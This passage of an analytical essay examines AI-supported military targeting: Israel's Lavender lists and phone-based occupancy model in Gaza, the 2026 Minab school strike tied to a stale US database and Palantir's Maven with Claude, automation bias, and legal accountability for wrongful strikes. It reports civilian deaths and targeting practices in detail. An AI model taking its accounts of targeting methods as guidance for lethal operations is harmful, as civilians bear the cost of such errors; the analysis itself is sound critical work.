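Abraham's sources also differ about how long the practice lasted. They said the army approved Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. But one of them, E., said mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Another said everyone Lavender marked went into the tracking system a few weeks later. If E. is right, the army may have relied on the unchecked lists only briefly. Dated strike records could resolve the disagreement.

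The testimony cannot show how many strikes began with Lavender or how many people died in them. Abraham writes that thousands died because of the program's decisions, but his sources also say that the army stopped checking whom it had killed in strikes on junior suspects. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military used the tools, or how much it combined them with other intelligence.

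The researcher Noah Sylvia writes in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders cannot fully assess the claims without access to the systems, but he thinks the number of targets supports the claim that people did not thoroughly analyse each one. The number is weak evidence on its own. The 22,000 targets struck by mid-December amount to just over 300 a day, and Kingsley reports that hundreds of intelligence officers were looking for targets, so they could in principle have spent hours on each. The officers' own descriptions of their work are better evidence that some of them did not spend that long.

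### Estimating how many people are in a house

To estimate how many civilians a strike might kill, officers routinely used a simple statistical model, according to 17 soldiers and officials interviewed by the New York Times. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them the size of a few city blocks. It compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each sector with pre-war levels to estimate the share of residents who remained, and officers assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate:

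estimated occupants = pre-war residents × share of the sector's residents who remain

A house that normally held ten people would count as holding five if half the neighbourhood had left. Abraham's sources describe the same method and say that the army did not watch houses to check the estimate, although it had done so in earlier operations.

An estimate can be accurate for a sector and still be wrong for every house in it. Suppose a sector has 100 houses with ten residents each, and 800 of the 1,000 residents leave, so the model estimates two people per house. The 200 who remain have gathered in ten houses, 20 in each, and the other 90 are empty. If the army bombed houses at random, the average number of people in a bombed house would be two, as estimated. But a system that detects when a man comes home selects occupied houses, so each strike would hit a house with about 20 people, ten times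 the estimate.

The model can also miss people who have moved in from elsewhere. On 16 November 2023, Israel struck a street on the edge of Gaza City, saying it was targeting a Hamas tunnel. The bombing hit a house where 16 members of the Malaka family had lived before the war. Two surviving brothers told the New York Times that 52 people were inside and at least 42 died, and they drew a family tree with the names. Most people had left the surrounding neighbourhood. If one in five residents remained, the model would have estimated about three people in the house. Even if nobody had left, it would have estimated 16, because it started from the number of pre-war residents. The estimate officers used for this strike is not public.

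Phone data introduces further errors. A family without electricity to charge its phones looks much like one that has left, and phone reception failed across Gaza several hours before the Malaka strike. A phone near the edge of a sector may appear to be in the next one. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* adds that young children and elderly people may not carry phones. Comparing phone use with pre-war levels corrects for this only if those who stay have as many phones per person as those who leave.

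The population figures may also have been old. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found data on the 620 blocks in the source code of the military's evacuation website. The population figures were consistent with a ten-year-old census. The data also included the number of attacks in each block and the surnames of its largest extended families. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used the data.

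Just Security expects the IDF to argue that better information was not available early in the war, and that a rough estimate was preferable to none. Statistical estimates can be more accurate than intelligence reports. In the Second World War, Allied mathematicians used serial numbers from captured and damaged tanks to estimate that Germany was producing 246 tanks a month. Intelligence reports had put the figure at 1,400, and German records later showed that it was 245. But the mathematicians were estimating national production, not the number of tanks at a particular location. Their estimate was also checked afterwards, whereas the Israeli military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, according to 11 officers.

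Better methods were sometimes available. Officers could hack a target's phone to listen to the people around him, or trace the phones of a building's known residents, which could take more than an hour. From November 2023, senior American officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model was inaccurate, and Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to make more use of drones to look for civilians. These warnings weaken the argument that nothing better was feasible, especially for a target whom the army could watch for longer. Kingsley's later reporting also gives several reasons to doubt the accuracy of Israeli casualty estimates, contrary to Sylvia's claim in 2024 that there was no reason to doubt it given the sophistication of Israeli intelligence.

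### The software and the rules

Sylvia concludes that Israel used AI to expand and speed up its targeting, not to refine it, and that people are to blame for any inaccuracy. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch similarly told +972 Magazine that the technology is problematic, but that how armies use it is a matter of "human decisions". On this view, permissive rules did more harm than the software.

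A calculation supports this view for attacks on homes. One of Abraham's sources gave the example of an operative at home with ten civilians. In 100 such strikes, 1,000 civilians would die alongside the marked men. If ten of the marked men were also civilians, the total would be 1,010. Perfect identification would prevent ten strikes and save 110 civilians. A limit of five civilian deaths per strike would prevent all 100 strikes and save all 1,010 civilians, if officers knew how many people were inside. B. recalled that when the limit temporarily fell to five, attacking became very difficult because officers could not bomb a house with the whole family at home.

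However, permission to attack junior operatives at home has little effect if an army does not know who they are or where they live. In earlier wars, officers spent a long time building a case against each of a few dozen senior operatives. B. said the army wanted automation so that it could attack junior operatives too. The software probably increased the number of strikes, while the rules set how many civilians each strike was allowed to kill. No available evidence shows how many people would have died under the same rules without the software.

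Andersin recommends that commanders understand these systems better and take enough time to verify the targets they generate. Both would help with a name like those on Lavender's list, but they would help less if the rules allowed 20 civilian deaths for a correctly identified junior operative. Stricter rules also depend on accurate estimates of how many civilians are present. A limit of five civilian deaths would not have protected the Malaka family if officers believed only three people were in the house.

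## The Minab school strike and the American targeting system

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Video footage of a Tomahawk, a missile that Iran does not have, pointed to the United States, and critics quickly suspected that AI had played a part. It has since emerged that an American database still listed the building as part of a military base years after it had become a school, which is an older kind of error than any reported about Lavender. It is still disputed how that entry led to a strike and whether the targeting software made the mistake harder to catch.

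### Maven and Claude on the first day

American forces planned strikes in Iran with the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Maven as a single program that combines satellite images, radar and reports from human sources. Staff can plan a strike in it by clicking and dragging, in minutes rather than the hours or days it used to take. Maven can also suggest targets and help staff work out how to hit them, including the fuel and munitions needed. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran and help choose weapons.

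Maven uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, and accounts of Claude's role differ. Albergotti writes that it scans and summarises documents. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* makes the strongest claim, that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

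Some of this may be a difference of wording. If an officer asks for a summary of recent reports on a naval base and the summary names three buildings, one person might call them points of interest and another suggested targets. But the difference matters to anyone tracing a mistake, because an officer who reads a summary still has to decide what to nominate, while part of that decision is already made in a list of suggested targets.

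The 1,000 suggestions are also easy to confuse with the number of strikes, because American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither number shows how many of the targets they hit came from software. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, say the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. A base that has stood in the same place for years is a "deliberate" target, which staff select in advance from intelligence and satellite images. The compound in Minab was probably on an American target list compiled over decades and maintained by US Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East.

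Analysts can examine a target list prepared in advance before the strikes begin, so a pace of 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, does not rule out proper review. Albergotti reports that human reviewers would have checked the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. At half an hour per target, 21 analysts could check 1,000 targets in two 12-hour shifts. If Central Command had enough trained people, the number of targets does not by itself explain why reviewers missed a school.

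The American military may not have had enough targeting specialists. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's founding director, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of fighting terrorist groups, and that he was already struggling to recruit for it in 2017. According to The Decoder's summary of the interview, he also thinks a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

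### How part of a base became a school

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, in one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The change was also easy to discover in other ways. The schoolyard had colourful murals, and Albergotti notes that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Some pupils were children of Guard officers on the neighbouring base and others were local children, but all were civilians.

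An American analyst noticed the change in 2019. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, the analyst recorded it in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official target database. In the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, a US official similarly said that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike. The official said the discovery did not spread far enough among intelligence and military staffs, and the people who develop targets did not know of it.

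The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. American staff had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility and reviewed it several times without correcting the entry. In March, the New York Times reported a preliminary finding that the coordinates Central Command used on the day of the strike came from a Defense Intelligence Agency database that still treated the school as part of the Guard's compound, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

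The old satellite images that several accounts blame seem to be only part of the explanation. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, says the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the fence and the separate entrance had been there for at least three years. Either the reviewers' images were older than reported, or somebody looked at a building with its own fence and entrance and kept the old classification.

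The latter is quite possible. A fence inside a military compound does not prove there is a school behind it, and Albergotti's sources say that reviewers who did not compare current images with older ones had little reason to doubt the target. A recent photograph would have helped only if a reviewer had asked what the fence was for.

### Warnings and reviews before the strike

In July, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts telling staff to re-verify outdated intelligence. They said senior officials bypassed the alerts for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. The New Arab, which relays CNN's report, adds that analysts could not update everything before the strikes began.

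It is unclear whether that platform was part of Maven. Such an alert doesn't need machine learning, since a program only has to compare the date of the last check with today's date.

Ignoring such alerts would be easier to understand, though no easier to excuse, if most targets carried one. American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, according to the Los Angeles Times report. If nine entries in ten are marked as stale, the mark doesn't help an officer decide which to check first. A more useful rule might pick out buildings that are close to homes and have had no confirmed military use for five years. If that reduced 1,000 targets to 100, checking each for half an hour would take 50 hours. The United States and Israel also created most of the time pressure themselves, because they chose when to start the war.

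Target vetting is a formal but optional check of whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting.

Reviewers could also have asked for a pixel-by-pixel software comparison of satellite images. According to Albergotti's sources, they normally do so after noticing an anomaly. This is a serious weakness, because a reviewer whose old picture agrees with an old database entry sees no anomaly and so never requests the comparison that would reveal one. It is not known whether anyone requested a comparison for Minab.

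As another safeguard, the military keeps no-strike lists of protected sites such as schools, hospitals and mosques. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the staff of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office the Pentagon set up at Congress's direction in late 2022. Wes Bryant, who headed its assessments of civilian harm, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the center's work on updating the lists. A former Pentagon official described the bombing as a natural result of these cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

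The cuts cannot explain the original mistake. Bryant said that people at the Pentagon knew the list was out of date when he worked there, and the analyst's note had failed to reach the target database in 2019. The cuts did remove a group of people whose job was to find such mistakes, but nobody can say whether they would have found the one at Minab in time.

American doctrine leaves the decision to strike a target to a military commander, so a person approved this strike. It is uncertain whether Maven had recommended the building or only displayed an entry that people had put on the list years before. In either case, the information in front of the commander described a military site. Like the analyst in Christo's case, the commander could refuse but had no visible reason to.

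### The attack and the number of dead

On the morning of the strike, teachers in Minab heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and began phoning parents to collect their children. At 10:15, state media announced that schools across the country were closing. A teacher who survived said the first missile hit at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later, according to the Airwars (2026) incident record. A Red Crescent doctor said staff had moved some pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile struck there. The number of missiles is still uncertain, as Airwars records at least two and some reports mention three.

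Iranian state media put the death toll at 168. In April, the Minab prosecutor revised it to 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. Airwars checked names against several sources and counted at least 157 dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger.

A fact-finding mission that reports to the UN Human Rights Council published its findings in September. Some coverage, including *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026), prominently gives 157 dead, including 123 children, which matches Airwars's count. The mission's own figure appears to be slightly lower. *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) gives at least 156 dead, including 120 children. Adding the 22 civilians killed in a second strike, in the town of Lamerd, gives the mission's total of at least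 178 civilian deaths. These small differences do not affect the explanation of the school strike.

The mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. The Associated Press's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the experts ruled out both a stray missile and accidental damage from an attack on the nearby base. If they are right, the mistake was in what the missile's operators believed about the building.

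The experts found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. They described the school as clearly identifiable. According to Crust News, they also said the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". Their report is not legally binding. The White House dismissed it, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

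The United States has not formally acknowledged the strike, though it has come close. On 19 May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the Guard's base. President Trump at first blamed Iran, and in the summer he told reporters, "I don't think it was us."

### People, data or AI?

The earliest explanations blamed human error. Albergotti's sources said in March that human analysts had failed to recognise changes in satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or not added it to the database. Officials told the New York Times that the error was unlikely to have resulted from new technology and was a common human mistake in war. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

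Later reporting describes a larger role for AI. In September, Bloomberg described overreliance on Maven, whose users reportedly expected it to detect such errors. According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October that the Pentagon's unpublished investigation blames flawed intelligence, outdated images and overreliance on AI. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data.

heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* relays an explanation between the two. On this account, no language model caused the strike. An old entry went into a much faster, software-supported process, and people did not review it sufficiently before acting on it.

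These explanations conflict less than they appear to in the headlines, because relying too much on software is a human failure. Albergotti's sources could be right that people made the original error, and the Pentagon's investigators could be right that other people failed to catch it because they trusted the software. But Albergotti's conclusion that the suspicion of AI had "turned out to be wrong" was premature, because he published it on 18 March and investigators did not submit their findings to Central Command until April, according to Egypt Independent.

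The Pentagon's investigators had better access than anyone speaking to reporters in March, so their reported conclusion deserves more weight. But it is hard to use without knowing what they mean by overreliance. If analysts assumed that the software had compared old and new images when it had not, the remedy is to show them which checks it has run. If commanders moved too fast because Maven made it easy to turn a list into a set of strikes, better labels on the screen would not help much.

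Palantir's defence is reasonable about the entry itself, because the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the database. But a supplier still influences how users treat bad data. It can display the date of the last confirmation beside every target or leave it several clicks away, and it can make a warning easy or difficult to dismiss. If the alerts CNN described were in Palantir's software, the company has a good answer to that criticism too, because the software displayed the warning and officials proceeded anyway.

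### Testing the critics' argument on a stale record

The database entry for the Minab school rested on information about that particular building, and the information had once been true. The entry may well have been good individualised evidence when it was first made. No public account suggests that a model had learned to confuse schools with barracks, so the complaint that targeting tools act on correlations does not fit what is known about the strike.

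By 2026, though, the entry failed the sensitivity test that Enoch and colleagues propose for statistical evidence, because it would have read the same whether the building was still a naval facility or had become a school. The objection that an army would have believed the same thing about a civilian target therefore applies in full, even to a database from the 1980s. The planners of the Belgrade embassy bombing also worked without machine learning.

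The critics are right that the strike lacked factual grounding, but the known reason was not learned patterns. Defenders can fairly add that a machine-learning tool might have prevented the strike. Change detection is designed to detect new fences and entrances, and a language model with web search might have found the business listing.

That defence depends on somebody running the check. Over-reliance is dangerous here because, if users expected Maven to notice a school, they would have taken the absence of a warning as evidence that there was no school. The strength of that evidence depends on which checks the software ran. Suppose that five of 1,000 listed targets have become civilian buildings. If the software compares images for every target and catches nine in ten of these changes, an average of 0.5 civilian buildings will remain among the targets without a warning. If it has not made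 the comparison, all five will remain. The screen may look the same in both cases, so an officer may not know whether the comparison was made.

Much of the research on automation bias measures how often people accept a machine's wrong advice. Minab may have involved a less visible form of the bias, in which people accepted a target because the software had not flagged a problem. An army that tests its reviewers by planting known errors in their files could test for this by including a few schools that the software has not flagged.

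Software could also have contributed by speeding up targeting. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but argues that such systems amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgement. Part of this argument follows from simple arithmetic. If half a per cent of the entries on a target list are dangerously out of date, a force that strikes 100 listed targets a day will hit one such target every two days on average, and a force that strikes 1,000 will hit five a day.

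It is harder to show that this happened in Minab. Without Maven, the compound might have ranked too low for the first day, and somebody might have checked it during the following week. But a Guard base near the Strait of Hormuz could have been on the opening list in any war with Iran, even without modern software. Investigators cannot settle this from a count of strikes. They would need to know how planners ranked the compound before they used Maven, who moved it into the first day's strikes and what those people saw at the time.

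Amnesty International has asked for an investigation that covers how the military may have used AI in gathering intelligence, choosing targets and taking precautions. An earlier case shows why general statements about AI are not enough. In 2024, an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. That February, a Central Command official told Bloomberg that image-recognition software had helped find targets for American strikes in Iraq and Syria. The official's statement does not establish what the software contributed to the strike that killed al-Rawi.

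### The investigation and the changes since

According to CNN's sources, officials understood within days how the mistake had happened, but the public has waited much longer for an explanation. The military opened an independent investigation in March. An official cited by Egypt Independent attributes the delay after April to the need to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers. CNN also reported problems with a separate intelligence review, which The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* describes as delayed and Crust News says was never ordered.

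The Pentagon had still not published its findings in mid-October. Bloomberg reported then that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect a release until after the midterm elections on 3 November, although the report had been almost finished for months. The failures may well have been complicated, but that does not explain why publication should wait for an election. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Defense Department accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

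The military plans to rely more on Maven. According to heise online, an internal memo proposed making it a "program of record", which would secure long-term funding and extend it to every branch of the armed forces. An automated system called MARS is supposed to replace MIDB, the database behind the error, but it is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had pointed out long-standing problems in 2020. According to the Los Angeles Times, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database.

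Some targeting experts want to use AI to recheck old intelligence. A program could compare every entry with public sources such as Google Maps and flag any conflict for a person to review. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon moved in this direction after the Los Angeles Times article by announcing an initiative on AI agents. The idea is promising for a building like the one in Minab because a public listing is independent of the military's own file, whereas an agent that searched only MIDB would find the same old entry.

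Such a check would also produce false alarms, because schools and clinics often stand near bases, online maps contain mistakes, and an enemy who knew about the check could label a barracks as a school. If the program flagged 200 of 1,000 targets, spending half an hour on each would take analysts 100 hours. Commanders would also have to be willing to leave unresolved targets off the list, and faster software would not make them willing. The 2019 note never reached the target database, but the alerts about old intelligence did reach the officials planning the strikes, who reportedly bypassed them.

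## Who answers for a wrongful strike

In 2019, an American analyst who did not choose targets recorded that the building in Minab had become a school. The commander who approved the strike in 2026 could have stopped it but, as far as is publicly known, had never seen the note. A criminal court would judge each of them only by what that person knew and did. A state answers for its armed forces as a whole, so it can be responsible for a wrongful strike even if nobody is guilty of a crime.

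### The approving officer

The person who approves a strike is the most obvious defendant. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. Orenstein (2026) explains in *When Intelligence Fails* that a prosecutor must prove intent and knowledge, and that even gross negligence is not enough.

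Suppose the crates in Christo's building held flour. An officer who knew this and approved the strike anyway acted with intent. One who realised the software was often wrong in such cases and took the risk without good reason was reckless. One who never asked what was in the crates, although a careful officer would have, was negligent. An officer who made every feasible check and was still wrong made a reasonable mistake.

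An honest mistake of fact defeats a charge that requires knowledge, because someone who believes he is attacking a rocket store does not mean to attack a bakery. Under the Rome Statute, the mistake doesn't have to be reasonable if it means the officer lacked the required intent or knowledge. A machine's recommendation helps the defence by giving the officer a plausible reason for the belief. The prosecutor would have to show that the officer did not believe the recommendation.

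A known error rate makes this harder to judge. An officer who has heard that one name in ten on a list is wrong can still honestly believe that any particular man on it is a fighter. But if he approves 100 strikes from that list and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is mistaken is above 99.9 per cent. A prosecutor might call approving them reckless, and the defence might reply that informants are wrong just as often. Courts have not had to decide, as Bo (2025) reports in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI-enabled targeting system.

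A test that depends on what the officer actually knew also gives armies a reason to keep error rates from officers, since an officer who has never seen an error rate is harder to convict of ignoring it. Negligence offences avoid this problem. In Just Security, Orenstein recommends one of them, dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the American military code, as the more realistic charge for Minab. The prosecutor would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew of it or can reasonably be presumed to have known, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it, but not that the service member meant to hit a school.

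However, Article 92 applies only to people in uniform, and only when the failure can be traced to a particular person. A conviction also barely reflects the gravity of what happened, because the offence is neglecting a duty, not killing civilians. More serious charges fit badly too, because American military law has no separate list of war crimes and prosecutors must use ordinary offences such as murder. *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026) quotes Brian Cox, a retired military lawyer, who says that using these offences for targeting errors is like forcing a square peg through a round hole.

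### The commander

A commander who personally approves a strike is in the same legal position as any other approving officer. Commanders can also be charged separately, under command responsibility, for crimes their subordinates commit. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the prosecutor must show that forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime, and that the commander knew or should have known about it and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it.

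Orenstein describes a stricter test, under which the commander must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it. The statute applies that test to civilian superiors, but for military commanders it is enough that they "should have known" of the violation.

The lower standard may not help much when a tool has misled everyone. If the analyst honestly took Christo for a fighter, the analyst probably committed no war crime, which would leave the commander with no subordinate's crime to answer for. Convincing but wrong recommendations can therefore protect a commander who never sees them. The commander could still face a dereliction charge for neglecting a duty to have the tool tested.

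### Those who set thresholds and tempo

The people who choose a threshold or a daily quota may never see an individual target. Their duties come from the rule on precautions, which covers those who plan attacks. According to a commentary cited by Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, the duty to gather information before an attack can reach the highest levels of command, because senior commanders can take measures that junior ones cannot. Christo's analyst could not hire another translator in three minutes, but a headquarters could have done so months earlier.

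Failing to take precautions is unlawful but is not in itself a war crime. To convict a planner, a prosecutor would also have to prove the required state of mind and a causal link to the deaths. Bo expects criminal law to focus increasingly on omissions, such as failing to supervise a system, and on the risks a person could have foreseen.

Software can make it easier to prove that a commander's decision led to a particular death. If a commander lowers the threshold for the target list from seven to six and a strike then kills a man who scored six, the stored score shows that the man was listed because of that decision. An unwritten habit of accepting weak intelligence leaves no such record. It is harder to hold anyone responsible for the effects of faster review. If a headquarters cuts review time from half an hour to three minutes, investigators might estimate how many more errors get through,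 but they could rarely show that a longer review would have saved a particular person.

### The state

A state is responsible for violations of the law of war by its armed forces, and a claimant does not have to identify a guilty individual. Kumar writes that the state must make full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation, and must prosecute war crimes where appropriate. It makes little difference whether a violation began with a machine's recommendation, because the state's own forces chose to use the machine and act on its recommendation.

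Orenstein describes distinction as an objective duty, meaning that the target must actually be a military objective, so an honest mistake can still violate it. The United States considers a reasonable, good-faith belief sufficient. On that view, a mistaken strike based on a well-tested tool might not break any rule.

The duty to verify targets is a separate ground for holding the state responsible. If one office knows that a building is a school and fails to tell the office that selects targets, the planner may be blameless, but the state has still failed to take a feasible precaution. Knowledge held by different employees can count against the state even though no court could combine it to prove that one person had a guilty mind.

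Victims of wrongful strikes have trouble holding anyone legally responsible. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of some of the dead sued the United States and companies that helped build the ship's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an American appeals court rejected both sets of claims because they arose from combat. Iran also sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. In 1996 the United States, without admitting liability, agreed to a settlement that included $61.8 million for the victims' families.

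### The supplier

The *Koohi* decision suggests that it would be hard to sue Palantir or Anthropic in an American court over a wartime strike. Even without the exception for combat, a claimant in an ordinary product liability case would have to prove that a defect caused the harm. That would be difficult with a language model, because its output also depends on the user's question and data. Criminal liability would require proof of what a particular employee did and knew. Bo raises the possibility of charging programmers, or the officials who review the legality of new weapons, but considers the conditions for doing so unsettled.

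Defenders of military AI sometimes compare it with self-driving cars, which by some measures have fewer accidents than human drivers. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) calls the analogy imperfect at best because regulations and courts give carmakers reasons to make their products safe. Suppliers of targeting systems can often count on secrecy and the legal protection that comes with combat.

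Yet such a supplier may influence a strike more than a rifle manufacturer does. Its engineers may choose the features used to calculate a score, the default threshold, and whether an officer can dismiss a warning with one click. Palantir's reply that it does not own the underlying data is a good answer to one question about Minab, but it doesn't address those choices.

### Did the Minab strike break the law, and was it a crime?

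In *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, the legal scholars Diane Marie Amann and Tom Dannenbaum (2026) examine whether the available evidence shows a violation of the law of war. *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*, which they published a day later, takes up American accountability. Treating the two questions separately is useful because other lawyers are much closer to agreement on the first than on the second.

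Orenstein argues that a strike on a fixed building, based on information years out of date, is hard to reconcile with a duty to do everything feasible. The building's conversion was visible in unclassified satellite images. On 2 April, more than 100 experts based in the United States stated that the strike likely violated the law of war, and could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless. They included Michael Schmitt, who had defended the lawfulness of Israel's tools. The American position on good faith provides little defense, because a good-faith belief must also be reasonable. Unless the unpublished investigation reveals some obstacle to checking, the case for a violation is strong.

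Whether anyone committed a war crime depends largely on whether recklessness is enough:

| Legal route | Who would answer | State of mind that must be proved |
|---|---|---|
| Rome Statute, as Orenstein reads it | An individual | Intent and knowledge |
| War crimes as the Yugoslavia tribunal defined them | An individual | Intent or recklessness |
| Dereliction of duty in American military law | A service member | Negligence is enough |
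| State responsibility for failing to verify | The United States | None, but someone must show that its forces omitted a feasible precaution |

Orenstein concluded in March that the known facts fell well short of showing intent, since nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. Kumar relies on a broader standard that includes recklessness. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in its 2003 *Galić* judgment that someone who "recklessly attacks civilians acts willfully", and the Red Cross takes a similar view. Experts disagree about whether recklessness is enough, and the American military generally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately.

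Bo goes further than either in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). She argues that the failure was so apparent, and its result so foreseeable, that it is hard to deny that the targeting staff either intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one. The claim about intent seems too strong. A recent photograph would have made the school obvious, but that is not evidence of what the staff intended if they never looked at one. It is more plausible that they consciously accepted the risk, if they knew that they had not looked.

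CNN reported in July that officials had bypassed alerts about old intelligence. Orenstein, writing before that report, had considered command responsibility unlikely without evidence that commanders had received a specific warning. An alert that a file is old warns of a risk but doesn't show that the building is now a school, so it supports a charge of recklessness better than one of intent. Prosecutors would need to know the alert's wording, who dismissed it, and how many other targets carried one. If nearly all did, dismissing it suggests less about this building and more about how commanders ran the whole campaign.

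According to Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, the UN fact-finding mission concluded that the strike was an indiscriminate attack resulting from a reckless failure to verify the target. Rona thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. The word "indiscriminate" needs explaining, because it normally describes an attack that is not directed at a specific military objective, such as random shelling. The mission also found that the missiles hit the intended building, so the word fits only if attacking a building without checking what it is does not count as directing the attack at a military objective.

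The mission's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", is lower than a criminal conviction requires. The mission also lacked American cooperation. According to Shalev, its investigators wrote to Washington three times and received no reply.

Orenstein also asks whether anyone reassessed the target between missiles. The first two reportedly landed less than a minute apart, which would have left almost no time to do so. If so, investigators should ask instead why planners assigned more than one missile to a building that nobody had rechecked.

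In *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, Trumbull (2026) argues that the law cannot provide the clarity the public wants immediately after an attack kills civilians. That is true in the first days, because the legal judgment depends so much on what the attackers knew. But Trumbull's article appeared in September, more than six months after the strike, and by then the main obstacle was that the Pentagon had not published its investigators' findings.

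### Is there a responsibility gap?

Philosophers and lawyers use the terms "responsibility gap" and "accountability gap" for cases in which a wrong has occurred but nobody can properly be held responsible for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004 for learning machines in general, and Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons in 2007. If a machine selects a target in a way that nobody intended or could foresee, the operator lacks a guilty mind, the programmer is remote from the attack, and the machine cannot be punished. The same gap may arise with decision support, even though a person approves the target, if that person honestly relied on a faulty output.

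An essay from the Prindle Institute (2026) applies the idea to Minab in an openly speculative reconstruction. In it, software presents the building as a target because of faulty intelligence, reviewers don't check it carefully enough, and several small errors add up to a tragedy for which it is hard to say who is responsible.

In the article that Bo answers, international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller replies that human warfare already has a comparable gap. He points out that a soldier commits no crime by attacking a vehicle he genuinely believes is an enemy tank, or by firing a normally reliable missile that malfunctions. On this view, a gap created by autonomous weapons is an objection to them only if it is larger than the existing one. Heller also expects the weapons to misidentify fewer targets, which would leave fewer deaths to answer for.

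The size of an accountability gap depends on whether one measures the number or the share of wrongful strikes without an identifiable culprit. Suppose officers working by hand carry out 100 wrongful strikes, and investigators can identify a culpable person in 20 of them. With a better tool, officers carry out 50 wrongful strikes, and investigators can identify a culpable person in five. The number without a culprit falls from 80 to 45, which supports Heller, but the share rises from 80 to 90 per cent, which worries his critics. Civilians have good reason to prefer the second situation, at least until officers become less careful because they expect no consequences.

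Bo accepts that a gap already exists but denies that it is inevitable. It exists partly because states have mostly criminalised intended harm and have lacked the political will to pursue the rest. She cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how responsibility disappears even when no AI is involved. The analyst who estimates casualties feels that the commander forced an unrealistic figure, the commander believes he acted on good information, and everyone blames the intelligence.

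She also argues that the comparison cannot be made cleanly, because nobody has good statistics on human targeting errors, and because human and machine errors are now hard to separate when people label the data and software then influences what people decide. This is a problem for critics too, since without a comparison they cannot show that AI has widened the gap. Her point about inevitability is more useful. If states could narrow the gap in human warfare and have chosen not to, its existence there is a poor excuse for leaving the same gap when software is used.

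### Does "a human decided" secure accountability?

Blame may also fall on the wrong person. Bo cites research on aviation accidents which found that responsibility stayed with the pilot even as automated systems took more control of flights. Some cases involving self-driving cars follow the same pattern. *Bad, Mad, and Cooked*, Kate Devitt's study of responsibility in military teams of people and AI, warns that the person nearest the machine may take the blame for faults made elsewhere.

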